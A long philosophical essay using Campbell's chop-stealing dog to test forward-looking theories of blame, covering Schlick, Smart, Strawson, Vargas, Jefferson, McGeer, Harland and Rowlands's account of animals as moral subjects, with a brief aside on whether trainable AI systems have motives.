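# Animal training as a test case for blaming machines and persons

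## How punishing a dog became a test for theories of blame

Some philosophers justify blame and punishment on the grounds that they improve later conduct. Punishment can improve the conduct of dogs as well as people, yet hardly anyone thinks a dog deserves moral blame, so trained animals have become a standard test of such theories. The test goes back to C. A. Campbell's *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951). Campbell, a philosopher in Glasgow, imagined a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may stop it from stealing again. If being improvable by punishment were enough for moral responsibility, people ought to hold the dog morally responsible for the theft, but they don't.

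Forward-looking blame is justified by its good effects on later conduct, whatever the wrongdoer deserves. A teacher blames in this way when scolding a pupil to make the pupil work harder next week. Backward-looking blame is justified by what the wrongdoer did, the attitude behind it, and what he or she deserves for it. The same scolding can be justified in both ways, and people seldom ask which they have in mind. Philosophers disagree about which justification makes blame right, and about whom it is right to blame at all.

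The moral influence theory, the boldest of the forward-looking views, holds that an agent is responsible if praise, blame, reward or punishment can improve its behavior. Jefferson (2019) points out in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* that a philosopher could justify blame by its effects and still use another criterion to decide who is open to blame. The moral influence theory uses the effects for both purposes, and the dog is a problem for the second.

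### Schlick and Smart on whom to blame

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers, defended a version of the theory in *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930. He was answering an old argument that if laws of nature settle everything people do, nobody acts freely or is responsible for anything. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will*, traces much of his reply to David Hume. The reply distinguishes the laws of a state, which compel people to do what they otherwise would not and are backed by punishment, from laws of nature, which only describe what always happens. Psychologists who describe how motives lead to choices do not force anyone to choose, just as astronomers do not force a planet along the path they describe. For Schlick, people who act without hindrance from something like a locked door, a chain or a gun are free in the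 only sense that matters for responsibility, even if earlier causes fixed their choice.

Schlick's reason for treating that as the only sense that matters was that people who ask who is responsible for a wrong want to know whom to punish. He saw punishment as an "educative measure", in a phrase that Campbell quotes, rather than as repayment for the past. It gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and gives other people a motive not to copy it. Asking who is responsible therefore means asking whose motives punishment can usefully change. Schlick described this as finding "the correct point of application of the motive", and added that "behind it lurks no mysterious connection between transgression and requital", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes him.

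The proposal fits many ordinary judgments. When one person forces another at gunpoint to commit a crime, people blame the one with the gun, whose motives are the ones society needs to change. Schlick explained the reluctance to punish people with severe mental deficiencies the same way, because promises and threats would be futile. He could also explain why nobody blames the great-grandparent from whom an offender inherited a vicious temper. Nobody can work out how much the ancestor contributed, and punishment cannot influence the dead.

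Thirty years later Smart (1961), in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, illustrated the same idea with two schoolboys. One, Tommy, is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments don't affect whether he repeats his negligence. The other is merely lazy, and a threat will get him to do his homework. Smart was willing to suppose that the lazy boy's environment alone determines whether he works, but he pointed out that "one part of the environment is the threatening schoolmaster". So even if determinism is true, and earlier causes fix everything that happens, the schoolmaster's threats have as much point as before, because they are among those causes.

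According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart also held that blaming someone involves both "dispraising" the behavior, which means only grading it as bad, and ascribing responsibility for it. Ascribing responsibility means assuming that the agent would have refrained if given a motive to. A teacher can therefore dispraise the stupid boy's work without blaming him, but can blame the lazy boy, who would have done better if given a motive.

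### Campbell's objection, premise by premise

Campbell aimed the example of the dog at Schlick, ten years before Smart wrote, but it applies to both. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If the moral influence theory is true, then any agent whose later conduct punishment can improve is morally responsible for what it did.
2. Punishment can improve the later conduct of a dog that steals chops.
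3. The dog is not morally responsible for stealing them.
4. Therefore the moral influence theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the theory has to reject a premise or change the theory. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Scolding may not work well on dogs, but it is enough for the argument that some punishment improves some dog's motives.

Premise 3 rests on ordinary judgment, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists animals, along with very young children, among those generally taken to lack the capacities that responsibility requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* notes that people readily praise a loyal pet but could not blame one, however dissatisfied they were with it. This seems to hold even when a dog kills a child. The authorities usually destroy the dog, but the philosopher Mark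 Rowlands observes in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Good Dog?* that people generally justify this by safety, not blame. Courts once put animals on trial, but few people want to revive the practice.

How much ordinary judgment matters depends on what the theory is meant to do. Schlick said that he was analyzing what people mean by "responsible", so a case in which people plainly don't use the word as the analysis predicts is direct evidence against him. The case is harder to use against Smart, who in a later restatement (1984) called the common idea of free will inconsistent, or close to it, and doubted that all the distinctions people draw about responsibility are rational. Someone who holds that view can say that ordinary speakers are wrong about the dog. The theory is then a proposal for reform, and its defender has to show that the change would be an improvement, as Jefferson says of such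 proposals generally.

The dog was one of several counterexamples, and not all of them involve improvement without blame. Campbell pointed out that people hold the dead responsible for the present state of things, although nobody can improve the dead. People also make allowances for an offender with a bad upbringing, although there is no reason to think that such a person is harder to influence than anyone else. A case closer to the dog is that of a sincere but muddled citizen who, at great personal sacrifice, does as his duty something that endangers the public. Others might well put pressure on him to stop, and the pressure might work, but they would not think him wicked and might even admire him. "Punishment", in Schlick's purely educative sense, can improve this man even though people do not blame him, so a defender of the theory cannot remove the difficulty just by restricting the theory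 to human beings.

One possible repair to Schlick's theory is to hold an agent responsible if punishment could *in principle* improve its motives, even if no one can now punish it. Campbell considered this but thought Schlick could not accept it, because the whole point of the theory was to control future conduct. Bonicalzi finds that part of the criticism unpersuasive, arguing that what mattered to Schlick was that the agent in whom the causes of the act came together could in theory be identified. If Bonicalzi is right, the dead are no longer a problem for the theory, because punishment could have altered their motives, but the dog still is, because punishment can improve it in practice as well as in principle.

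### Whether the dog "couldn't help it"

Campbell also argued that people excuse the dog because they suppose it "couldn't help it". They see the theft as a link in an unbroken chain of causes and effects, which is not how they usually think of human choices. From this he concluded that responsibility requires "contra-causal" freedom, the power to have chosen differently even if everything about oneself and one's circumstances had been the same. He reasoned that people are blamed for failing to do what they ought to have done, and that saying someone ought to have acted differently implies that they could have. Blame therefore implies that the person could have acted differently, which Campbell took to mean that no chain of causes had already determined what the person would do.

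The objection does not need the explanation, which is far more contentious. Premise 3 is only that the dog is not responsible. Someone who believes that causes settle a person's choices as thoroughly as a dog's can accept the premise and look for some other difference between the master and the dog. The case of the muddled citizen suggests that blame must depend on other things too. On Campbell's own view, the citizen may well have been able to choose otherwise, and blaming him seems wrong because he meant well.

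Smart complained that nobody had made clear what contra-causal freedom is, given that it is supposed to be neither the effect of prior causes nor pure chance. Campbell had invited readers to look inward when duty conflicts with their strongest desire, and to notice that both courses are open. Smart doubted that looking inward could give the phrase a meaning. He thought that people ordinarily say something "could have" happened when it would have happened under different conditions. If a climber dislodges a rock and it just misses a companion, the climber says that it could have killed him, meaning that it would have if it had started a little differently. In the same way, an ordinary thief could have done otherwise because a greater certainty of detection would have stopped him, while a kleptomaniac would have stolen regardless. Bonicalzi notes that many scholars now think it is much less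 clear than Campbell assumed that the everyday idea of free will includes uncaused choices.

This reply to Campbell has an awkward consequence for Smart, though. Suppose the dog, remembering an earlier scolding, would have left the chops alone if its master had been standing by the table. Then the dog could have done otherwise in exactly the sense that the thief could. It would have refrained if given a motive to, and that is all Smart meant by ascribing responsibility. He can reject the explanation that the dog couldn't help it, but then he cannot explain why people excuse the dog.

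### Why a dog is harder to dismiss than a thermostat

Turning down a thermostat that overheats a room improves its later behavior but changes no motive, so it is not a counterexample to Schlick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a faulty machine and a cracked mug to make a more general objection to forward-looking blame. It is useful for everyone to know that these objects are faulty, but nobody would call them blameworthy, and on a purely forward-looking view people seem to deserve criticism only in the way the machine and mug do. Schlick and Smart can at least answer that threats have no effect on a mug.

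They can't say this of the dog, which wants the chops and learns from what happens after it takes them. It may be both tempted and wary the next time it sees a plate of chops. Trainers rely on operant conditioning, which uses rewards or penalties after a behavior to change how often it occurs. Instruction instead addresses the learner's understanding of what is required. A schoolmaster can instruct the lazy boy by explaining what homework is for and why it is his job to do it. But Smart's account doesn't require such an explanation, since a penalty that simply made idleness unpleasant would serve as well if it worked. Jefferson argues that rewarding or punishing a dog is not holding it responsible, and that Smart's account makes it hard to distinguish holding someone responsible from operant conditioning.

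Some machines now learn from correction too. An AI system is trainable if feedback can change its behavior. This can happen within a conversation, where a user's correction becomes part of the text the system uses to produce its next answer, or through training that changes its parameters, the internal numbers on which its answers depend. Unlike a thermostat, such a system can change its later behavior depending on which of its earlier answers people approved, but that alone does not settle whether it has motives, as a dog does.

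The dog also differs from the thermostat in that owners scold it in earnest. They raise their voices and feel cross, and some believe the dog knows what it did. If scolding were always a calculated technique, it would be easy to say that people merely train the dog and don't blame it. Because owners feel cross, that is harder to say, and a distinction P. F. Strawson drew in 1962 helps show why.

Strawson contrasted two attitudes that one person can take toward another. People take the participant attitude when they are involved with someone in a relationship. They care whether the other person shows them good will, ill will or indifference, and they can feel resentment, gratitude, hurt and forgiveness. People who take the objective attitude see the other as someone to manage, cure or train. They can feel fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, and they can at most pretend to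 quarrel. Strawson also distinguished pleas that excuse an act from pleas that remove the agent from the participant attitude. Someone who says "He didn't mean to" is asking the injured party not to resent this injury, but still treats the agent as a person who could be resented for another. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking the injured party to see the agent differently altogether. "It's only a dog" seems to work like the plea about the child.

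This distinction let Strawson agree with Campbell that the forward-looking theorists had left something out, but disagree about what it was. The usefulness of blame in regulating behavior, he wrote, "is not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. Strawson thought they had left out the participant attitude, which doesn't require a break in the chain of causes. In the case of the chops, this suggests that the master manages the dog but would resent a guest who did the same thing. However, Strawson was writing about attitudes toward human beings, and he allowed that the two attitudes can mix even in a single situation. A cross owner may partly manage the dog and partly resent it. Smart would not have been much troubled that his account left out resentment. Jefferson reports that Smart wanted people to give up any emotions that depend on a leftover belief in uncaused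 choice. Blaming a person would then be more like correcting a dog, which Smart might have considered an improvement.

### What a forward-looking theorist can reply

A defender of the moral influence theory might deny premise 3 and say that the dog is to blame. Some students of animal behavior have supported this view. *The Mental Homologies of Mammals* (2017) argues that mammals live by social rules, that pets and working animals learn right from wrong in their dealings with people and choose between them, and that they are therefore responsible for their actions "like children". The comparison gives limited support, since very young children are a standard example of those who are not responsible. The argument also relies on facts about rules and choices that are not part of the moral influence theory, on which blame depends only on whether correction works. For Schlick or Smart, "the dog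 is to blame" could mean no more than that the dog took the chops, that this was bad, and that scolding will help. An opponent can accept all of this and still deny that the dog is to blame, because the opponent uses "blame" to mean something the dog would have to deserve.

A more popular response is to add a condition that people meet and dogs don't. Smart's later work suggests one, proposing that the test of diminished responsibility might be an inability to be influenced "by threats or by reasonable argument" about the likely consequences of one's actions. Read naturally, this exempts only those whom neither can influence, so it doesn't exempt a dog that responds to threats. A theorist could exempt the dog by requiring responsiveness to argument. Manuel Vargas and Jefferson have repaired the theory along related lines, by making it the purpose of blame to build up responsiveness to moral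 reasons, the capacity to notice morally relevant facts and act on them. If the only reason for adding such a condition is that it excludes dogs, the theorist has conceded Campbell's point and used a definition to hide it. And if the condition does explain who is responsible, it is unclear whether the theory still needs the power of punishment to improve conduct for that purpose, or only to justify the practice of blaming those who meet the condition.

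The remaining option is to drop the assumption that an agent is either fully open to blame or morally on a level with the thermostat. Philosophers already distinguish a moral patient, whose interests count morally, from a moral agent, which is morally responsible for what it does and so can be praised or blamed. A dog is a moral patient on almost any view, since it is wrong to torment one. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) proposes an intermediate status, the moral subject, which is a being that is at least sometimes motivated by moral reasons. He argues that some animals are moral subjects without being responsible for what they do.

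A forward-looking theorist needs further argument to use this category, because Rowlands defines it by what motivates the animal, while the moral influence theory is about how correction can change the animal. A dog that leaves the chops alone only because it expects a scolding has improved as much as Schlick's standard requires, but that improvement does not make it a moral subject.

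## The view that blame should build responsiveness to moral reasons

Schlick and Smart thought blame was justified if it made people behave better. In newer forward-looking theories, Manuel Vargas, Jefferson and Victoria McGeer also justify blame by its good effects, but they want it to make people more responsive to moral reasons. A scolding that only stops Campbell's dog from stealing chops does not do that. If no scolding could make a dog more responsive to moral reasons, there is no point in counting dogs among those open to blame.

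Some reasons for this change have nothing to do with dogs. Suppose a father wants his son to stop hitting his sister. He can punish hitting so harshly that the boy never does it in front of him, or he can get the boy to care that it hurts her. The first method works only while the father is in the room, and only for hitting, since the boy may discover that he isn't punished for pinching. A boy who cares about hurting his sister can see for himself why pinching is wrong, as well as other things his father never thought to forbid. So even a parent interested only in behavior has a reason to try to change what the child cares about. This partly answers the suspicion that theorists add responsiveness to moral reasons just to exclude dogs.

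### Vargas's agency cultivation model

Vargas set out the best-known version in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks the ordinary idea of responsibility includes something like Campbell's contra-causal freedom, and that nothing known about the world makes it plausible that people have this freedom. He proposes to revise the idea rather than give up blame, and he looks for a justification in what praise and blame do for people. He says they "develop and sustain a valuable form of agency", as quoted in Harry Harland's *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* (2020), a critique of Vargas in The Journal of Ethics.

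Blame first works as an outside incentive. A small girl grabs a toy, sees that the adults are cross, and gives it back to make them stop. At this stage she responds to blame as Schlick's offender does. After enough of this, Vargas argues, people often internalize the norm and follow it for its own sake. The girl then leaves other children's toys alone even when no adult is likely to object. If all goes well, she comes to track moral considerations. She notices that a toy belongs to someone who would miss it, and this affects what she does. Vargas says "considerations" rather than "reasons" to avoid suggesting that she must work anything out.

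Vargas then gives a separate test of who is responsible. The agent needs the ordinary features of agency, such as beliefs, desires, the ability to carry out plans, and a fair idea of what actions lead to. It must also be able to detect the relevant moral considerations and govern itself by them. An agent can fail once and still have this ability. For example, a commuter who doesn't notice that a pregnant passenger needs his seat still has it if he would have noticed and stood up in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. Vargas defines "suitable" and "relevantly similar" by whatever standard would do most to cultivate moral agency.

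According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these newer accounts justify the general system of praising and blaming by its tendency to foster moral agency. Someone can therefore be to blame even when blaming him on a particular occasion will do him no good. Schlick's and Smart's accounts had difficulty with such cases.

Vargas can answer Campbell by rejecting the premise that any agent whose conduct punishment can improve is responsible. He says his model draws the line "in exactly the right place", because infants and most other animals lack the faculties for grasping moral considerations. The model also explains a difference that the older theory could not. A homeowner is right to be really angry at a spiteful houseguest who scribbles on the wallpaper, but should be half-heartedly angry at most with a toddler who does the same. On the older theory, the owner should be equally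 severe with both if severity would improve them equally. On Vargas's, wholehearted blame includes the judgment that its target is a responsible agent, which is false of the toddler. Presumably it is false of a dog too, so an owner may use a stern voice with the dog but would be mistaken to blame it wholeheartedly.

### Would the dog leave the chops alone unobserved?

A natural test of whether someone has internalized a norm is whether they follow it when nobody is looking. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, whose work Vargas draws on, describe people who have internalized a rule as keeping it even when they have little to gain, no reputation to protect and little chance of being caught. Harland contrasts this with a misanthropic dog walker who picks up her pet's droppings only to avoid a fine. Watching her in an empty field at night would be more informative than watching her on a busy street,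 which would not reveal her motive because people often have both an internalized norm and a wish to avoid penalties, and either might be enough.

The same test can be done with the chops. The master puts them on the table and goes out. If the dog eats them, its earlier restraint depended on his presence, and it has not internalized anything. If the dog leaves them, the result is harder to interpret. It may expect a scolding when he comes back, or past scoldings may have given it an aversion to food on tables that no longer depends on expecting anything. Harland counts a motive as intrinsic when it doesn't depend on expecting personal benefit or harm, and such an aversion fits that definition. Operant conditioning alone might therefore be enough for the dog to pass the test.

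This can also happen to people. Harland describes John, who grows up in a society that condemns homosexuality. As an adolescent he resists his desires out of fear of hell and ostracism. The fear fades but the aversion stays, and he comes to regard homosexuality as something he just knows to be wrong. John would pass any test of whether he complies when unobserved. But he has not become more responsive to moral reasons, because there is no moral reason against homosexuality.

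The test is good at identifying agents who behave only under supervision, but an agent can pass it without being moved by the reason behind the norm. Checking for that would require cases where the reason and the trained cue call for different behavior. A person who cares whose food it is leaves a stranger's sandwich on a park bench and eats her own dinner off a table. A dog that has only learned to avoid food on tables would take the sandwich and hesitate over the dinner. For Vargas's line to hold, it has to rest on the last stage of his account, where the agent tracks moral considerations, and much depends on how little he is willing to count as tracking them.

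### Jefferson's variant

Vargas justifies blame by its effects but uses a separate test to identify responsible agents. Jefferson uses those effects for both purposes, as Smart had. On this account, someone is a responsible agent because being held responsible can develop or sustain their moral agency.

That sounds close to the theory that Campbell attacked. Jefferson is aware of the danger and has complained that Smart's account makes it hard to tell holding someone responsible from operant conditioning. Jefferson's own account differs in the kind of benefit it expects from blame. People who punish a dog, Jefferson says, only want to change its behavior and don't expect it to understand why what it did was wrong. Holding someone responsible aims at moral thought as well as action, so it makes sense only with those who can in principle understand moral reasons, and Jefferson says that "dogs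 do not qualify."

However, the argument depends on what dogs can understand, not on what people expect of them. If some dog could come to understand, even dimly, that it had hurt someone, Jefferson's theory would have to count it as responsible, whatever its owner expected. The theory sets the conditions for responsibility and leaves it to the study of animals to find out whether any dog meets them. That seems reasonable, but it makes the exclusion of dogs less secure than Jefferson's four words suggest.

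Jefferson accepts some implications that Campbell used as objections to Schlick. On this view, the dead can no longer be influenced, so strictly speaking they are not blameworthy now, though they may well have been when they were alive. Condemning them can still have a point, because living people care about what others will say of them later. Someone who could never be brought to recognize a moral reason, as some philosophers believe is true of psychopaths, would not be morally responsible either. People could still call such a person callous and use threats to keep him in check, but they would be managing his behavior much as they manage a dog's.

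Jefferson also wants to keep resentment, which Smart was ready to give up. Anger makes wrongdoing less attractive, and people who blame without thinking about improvement may bring about more improvement than people who constantly aim at it. A friend who has been let down can look back at what the other person did, and the attitude behind it, and feel hurt without treating the quarrel as a chance to teach them something. The educational effects become relevant when someone asks whether reactions like this are worth having at all.

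If blame is justified partly by its effects on everyone, it could be used on those who are not responsible. For example, a mother might scold the dog loudly for stealing so that her children learn not to steal. Jefferson, whose own examples are human, replies that benefits to others cannot override a person's right not to be blamed when he is not blameworthy. Jefferson adds that blaming those who can't understand develops nobody's moral agency, because the blamer misjudges what can fairly be expected of them. That is an empirical claim, and I would expect the children to learn something from the scolding, though perhaps only that their mother shouts when someone steals.

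McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, defends a related view as an alternative to two others. On the first, a community's accepted norms of blaming determine who is responsible, just as norms of fashion determine what is fashionable. A whole community could then never be mistaken in leaving dogs out. On the second, blame responds to something that agents have anyway, as human eyes respond to whatever makes things red. A likely candidate is the capacity to understand moral demands and live up to them, and everyone could be wrong about whether dogs have it. McGeer thinks neither view gives a satisfying account of why people genuinely deserve blame. She proposes instead that attitudes such as resentment and gratitude help to develop and maintain the capacities that make someone responsible. If so, leaving dogs out is more than a convention, provided that resenting a dog does not help build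 those capacities in it.

### Harland's critique: consoling apes and helpful rats

Vargas has a broad view of what counts as responding to a moral consideration. The response can involve a "nagging feeling" or a "dim hope", and it may be purely a matter of feeling. The agent need not be conscious of the consideration or recognize it as a moral one. One of his examples is being able to see that a quiet friend needs consoling. He has good reason to take this view, because many decent people act well without reflecting, and excluding them would be a worse fault in a theory than including a dog.

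Harland replies that many small children and animals can do this. Jane Goodall observed chimpanzees and bonobos soothing defeated friends and adopting orphans. In a 2011 experiment, rats freed caged companions and shared food with them. Children between eighteen and thirty months old respond to another's distress by offering toys or hugs, or by fetching an adult. If feeling is enough for moral agency, these animals and children seem to qualify, at least where distress is concerned. Harland concludes that Vargas has drawn the line where Schlick and Smart drew it, and that Vargas's model is the moral influence theory under another name.

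A rat might open a cage because it wants company, not because its companion is distressed. The consoling apes are harder to explain away. But even if every example holds, Harland's conclusion goes too far. Punishment can change the behavior of many animals that show no sign of consoling anyone, so the two theories still pick out different groups.

Vargas also has a reply that Harland does not consider. Vargas assesses whether an agent is responsible with respect to a particular type of consideration in particular circumstances. A dog could be sensitive to its master's tears without having any concept of ownership. It would then not be responsible for stealing the chops, which would answer the example Campbell gave. But the same dog might be to blame for something else, such as continuing to play roughly with a puppy that yelps, and most people would find that almost as hard to accept as blaming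 it for the theft.

### Fred, and how much understanding to require

Vargas could avoid this by requiring more than feeling. Harland uses his other main example, Fred, to try to show the problem this would create for Vargas. Fred grows up in a liberal society that detests racism. As a boy he has racist impulses and acts on them cruelly. His parents take away his tablet computer, his teacher sends him to the naughty corner, and his friends are not allowed to play with him. He learns to hold back. After some years he no longer thinks about the penalties, but he feels a strong urge to suppress any prejudice in himself and is convinced that racism is wrong. When asked why people should treat all races alike, he can only answer, "They just should!"

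Fred's case goes as Vargas's model says it should, and the norm, unlike John's, is a good one. Yet Fred got his belief in the same way that John got his. Harland calls him a "moral drifter", who would have absorbed hateful views just as readily from different company. If Fred counts as a moral agent, the standard is so low that animals may meet it too. Vargas could raise it, for instance by requiring people to examine their moral convictions in the light of their other beliefs, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did. But that takes intelligence and creativity, and Harland sees little evidence that blame gives people more of either, which makes it doubtful that blame produces this more demanding kind of agency.

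Hegel had a similar worry about threatening people with punishment, which he compared to raising a stick at a dog. A threat may get people to do the right thing, but it is hard to see how it could get them to do so for the right reason.

Fred may already be capable of something between a nagging feeling and Dworkin's self-examination, though. "They just should!" is a poor argument, but it does answer a question about how people ought to behave. The story leaves open that Fred could recognize prejudice in a joke he has never heard before, or see that he owes someone an apology. A friend could point out that he treats one group worse than another, and he might be embarrassed. Jefferson's requirement that responsible agents can understand moral reasons could be read as setting the bar at about this level. Fred and most other unreflective people would then meet it, but the dog would not. Vargas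 could adopt this requirement too if he gave up the idea that feeling alone is enough.

Harland could insist that Fred is only a drifter, and would drop his belief in equality as soon as his friends did. In that case Vargas and Jefferson can agree that he isn't much of a moral agent, because he tracks only his friends' approval. But his upbringing alone doesn't show that he is a drifter, since nearly everyone, including people who later think hard about moral rules, first learns them under pressure from others.

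The middle position still needs evidence that blame builds this kind of understanding. Jefferson, following McGeer and Philip Pettit, suggests that it helps people to know that others will judge them and that they may have to justify themselves. This is plausible, but blame usually comes mixed with instruction. When a parent tells a child off and explains what was wrong, the child may learn only from the explanation. An experiment that compared explanation alone with explanation plus blame would test the theory more directly. Jefferson accepts that if present ways of blaming turn out not to foster moral agency, people should drop them where they can.

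Vargas's test of ability has another difficulty. Harland imagines a teacher who wants to know whether a rowdy boy could have responded to the reasons against disrupting the class. Under the test, she must ask whether he would have done so in enough relevantly similar situations. But Vargas tells her to set "enough" and "relevantly similar" by what best cultivates moral agency, so she must first find out whether blaming boys like him is good policy. Once she knows that, she no longer needs the test. Vargas might answer that the standard can be set once for everyone and then applied without further calculation, as a town sets a speed limit for safety and then checks only how fast people drive. The test would then be useful, but it still couldn't provide independent grounds for excluding the dog, because the standard would still depend on what blame can achieve.

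Vargas later describes the purpose of blame somewhat differently. *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021) argues that responsibility practices dispose people to follow the norms that make shared cooperative life possible, partly by signaling who is fit to cooperate with. This may better explain why people blame one another so much, but it doesn't obviously exclude dogs from blame, since some dogs also cooperate with people. A sheepdog, for example, follows the rules of its job, which it learned partly through correction. To exclude it, Vargas would still have to say that the relevant kind of cooperation requires some grasp of why the rules matter.

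### Why children are a different case

Young children, like dogs, are not fully responsible, yet adults blame them all the time, and few people think this is a mistake. The usual explanation is that children become responsible by being held responsible. Vargas can easily accept this because he separates the question of who is responsible from that of what justifies blame. McGeer objects that if the questions are separate, blaming people could be justified even when they are not responsible at all.

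Jefferson cannot appeal to such a gap and instead argues that responsibility comes in degrees. When little Jane kicks little Jimmy, an adult tells her off, asks how she would feel if someone kicked her, and perhaps cancels her half hour of computer games. The adult explains more and punishes less than with an older offender, and the anger may be partly an act. Jefferson describes this as holding the partially responsible partially responsible. This fits the finding Li, Hardecker and colleagues report in *Deriving beliefs about children's moral responsibility from capacity beliefs* that adults have detailed beliefs about when children develop and hold them responsible to some degree.

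For Jefferson, a person's degree of responsibility depends on how far moral reasons can move them. It can't depend simply on how easily blame influences them, or children would be more responsible than adults. A one-year-old who hits a playmate is too young to have any idea of wrongness, so the adult only takes the child's hand away and says "no". Jefferson calls this conditioning, and a sensible owner does much the same with a puppy.

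The main difference between the baby and the puppy at that moment is what they will become. In a few years the child will probably be able to understand why hitting is wrong, and adults prepare it for that by explaining things slightly before it can follow and asking for apologies before it can be sorry. Treating the child as a little more responsible than it is may help it become more responsible. Nobody has a similar reason to ask a puppy for an apology, because it will not grow into an agent who could mean one. A forward-looking theory is well placed to explain this difference, since it justifies blame by the capacities that blame can build.

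But a child's future does not make the child responsible now, and not every human being has the same future. Jefferson discusses severely autistic teenagers who do not speak, have intellectual disabilities, and attack their families under stress. Restraint may be necessary, but treating them as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and understanding. So being human doesn't in itself make someone a suitable target of blame. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, groups young children with animals for a different reason, arguing that both may already take part in responsibility practices.

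If responsibility comes in degrees, we can also ask why a dog should have none. Jefferson can reply that a dog has no concept of wrongness and, unlike the one-year-old, won't acquire one. But a dog that stops its rough play because the puppy is yelping may have noticed what makes rough play wrong, even without that concept.

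## Rowlands's view that animals act for moral reasons but are not to blame

Rowlands thinks an animal can act for a moral reason, in the same sense as a person, and still not be open to blame when it fails to. For example, a dog that stops playing roughly when a puppy yelps seems to respond to what makes rough play wrong. Rowlands defends this view in his book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). His favorite example is a surveillance video from a six-lane highway in Santiago, Chile, where a car had hit a dog and left it unconscious. Another dog weaved through the traffic to reach it and dragged it to the side of the road. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a podcast interview about the book, Rowlands remarks that the second dog used its paws rather than its mouth.

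In The Philosophers' Magazine, Rowlands sets the video of the dog beside other cases, such as hungry laboratory rhesus monkeys that refused food when taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. One of them kept refusing for twelve days. Rowlands doesn't claim that the video proves anything about the dog's motives. People who study animal behavior would have to settle whether any of these animals acted out of concern. He argues only that nothing in the ideas of morality and motivation rules it out, though most philosophers who have discussed the matter think something does.

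### Motivation without responsibility

Rowlands defines a moral subject as a being that is at least sometimes moved to act by moral considerations. Every moral agent is also a moral subject, but he thinks there can be moral subjects that are not agents. The term "agent" concerns how others may evaluate a being, while "subject" concerns what moves it.

Rowlands uses an example to show that someone can have a motive without being responsible for acting on it. He supposes that his wife has secretly hypnotized him, so that whenever she says "Rosebud", he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire explains his mopping as well as any other desire would, but he deserves no credit for the clean floor. The example doesn't show that such a motive could be moral, and Rowlands's opponents say it could not, because they think a motive is moral only in someone who controls it.

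### How an emotion can track a moral truth

If the dog in Chile acted for a moral reason, the reason must have been in its mind somehow, and the dog presumably didn't think "Suffering is bad." Rowlands finds the reason in an emotion. He holds that emotions, like beliefs, are about something and can therefore be wrong. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. If she didn't, his indignation is *mistaken*, because it depends on a false claim about what happened. If she did snub him, but he had been so unbearable at their last meeting that she was entitled to, his indignation is *misguided*, because it depends on the false claim that she did wrong.

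An emotion is morally laden if some moral claim has to be true for the emotion not to be misguided. More exactly, an emotion *E* is morally laden if and only if

1. *E* is about something, as a belief is; and
2. some moral claim *p* is true whenever *E* is not misguided.

On Rowlands's view, an animal's emotion can *track* a claim even if the animal cannot think that claim. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, a critical study of Rowlands, gives "This creature's distress is bad" as an example of what an animal's emotion might track.

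Suppose the dog on the highway felt concern. Its concern would have been mistaken if the shape on the road had been a rolled-up carpet, and misguided if there were nothing bad about a dog lying injured in traffic. There is something bad about it, so the concern fits the situation and the moral claim it tracks is true. The dog has the concern, and people who describe the dog supply the sentence that states the claim. They do much the same when they say the dog saw that its friend was on the highway, although it has no idea what a highway is. As Delon notes, the dog does have some belief in that case, which the sentence stands in for, whereas in the moral case it needs only the emotion.

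Read literally, the definition makes every emotion morally laden. The claim that torturing children for fun is wrong is presumably true whatever happens, so it is true whenever *E* is not misguided, even if *E* is a dog's delight in a ball. Rowlands can avoid this result because he also says that the truth of the moral claim makes sense of the emotion. The badness of the injury makes sense of concern for the injured dog, but the wrongness of torture doesn't make sense of delight in a ball. The definition then depends heavily on the idea of one thing making sense of another, which is much harder to state exactly than the rest of it.

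### What is enough to make an animal a moral subject

Rowlands gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for being what he calls a minimal moral subject:

- The animal is sensitive to the features that make a situation good or bad.
- It is possible to assess this sensitivity by moral standards, as fitting or unfitting.
- A reliable mechanism produces it.

To be sensitive in this way, the dog must feel concern *because* its companion is hurt, and would not have felt it if nobody had been hurt. The dog doesn't have to know the standard by which others assess its concern. Rowlands assumes that some things really are good or bad whatever the animal feels about them. He requires the reliable mechanism in order to exclude luck. A dog that pulled its companion off the road in a game of tug would have done some good, but only by chance. Rowlands calls the mechanism a "moral module", though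 he doesn't insist on the term. In a dog it might be a tendency to become distressed at another's distress and to try to end it.

A dog might find the sight of an injured companion unpleasant and act only to stop that feeling, as it might move away from a loud noise. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast, Rowlands says that a moral emotion has the welfare of another as its object. A dog that only wanted relief could get it by leaving. The dog in Chile went into the traffic instead, which is some evidence of concern, though hardly conclusive, since the dog may not have known that leaving would help.

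### The argument from control

The case against moral animals that Rowlands spends most of the book attacking goes roughly like this:

1. A motive is moral only if the one who has it ought to act on it or ought to resist it.
2. Nobody ought to do what he or she cannot do, so a motive can be moral only in someone who has control over it.
3. Control over a motive comes from the ability to scrutinize it.
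4. Dogs cannot scrutinize their motives.
5. Therefore dogs have no moral motives.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" comes from Kant. Rowlands quotes Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, for the idea that reflection distinguishes people from other animals. A frightened animal is aware of something frightening, but a frightened person is also aware that she is afraid and inclined to run, and can ask herself whether she should. Aristotle, too, held that an act is virtuous only if the person knows it is virtuous and chooses it for that reason.

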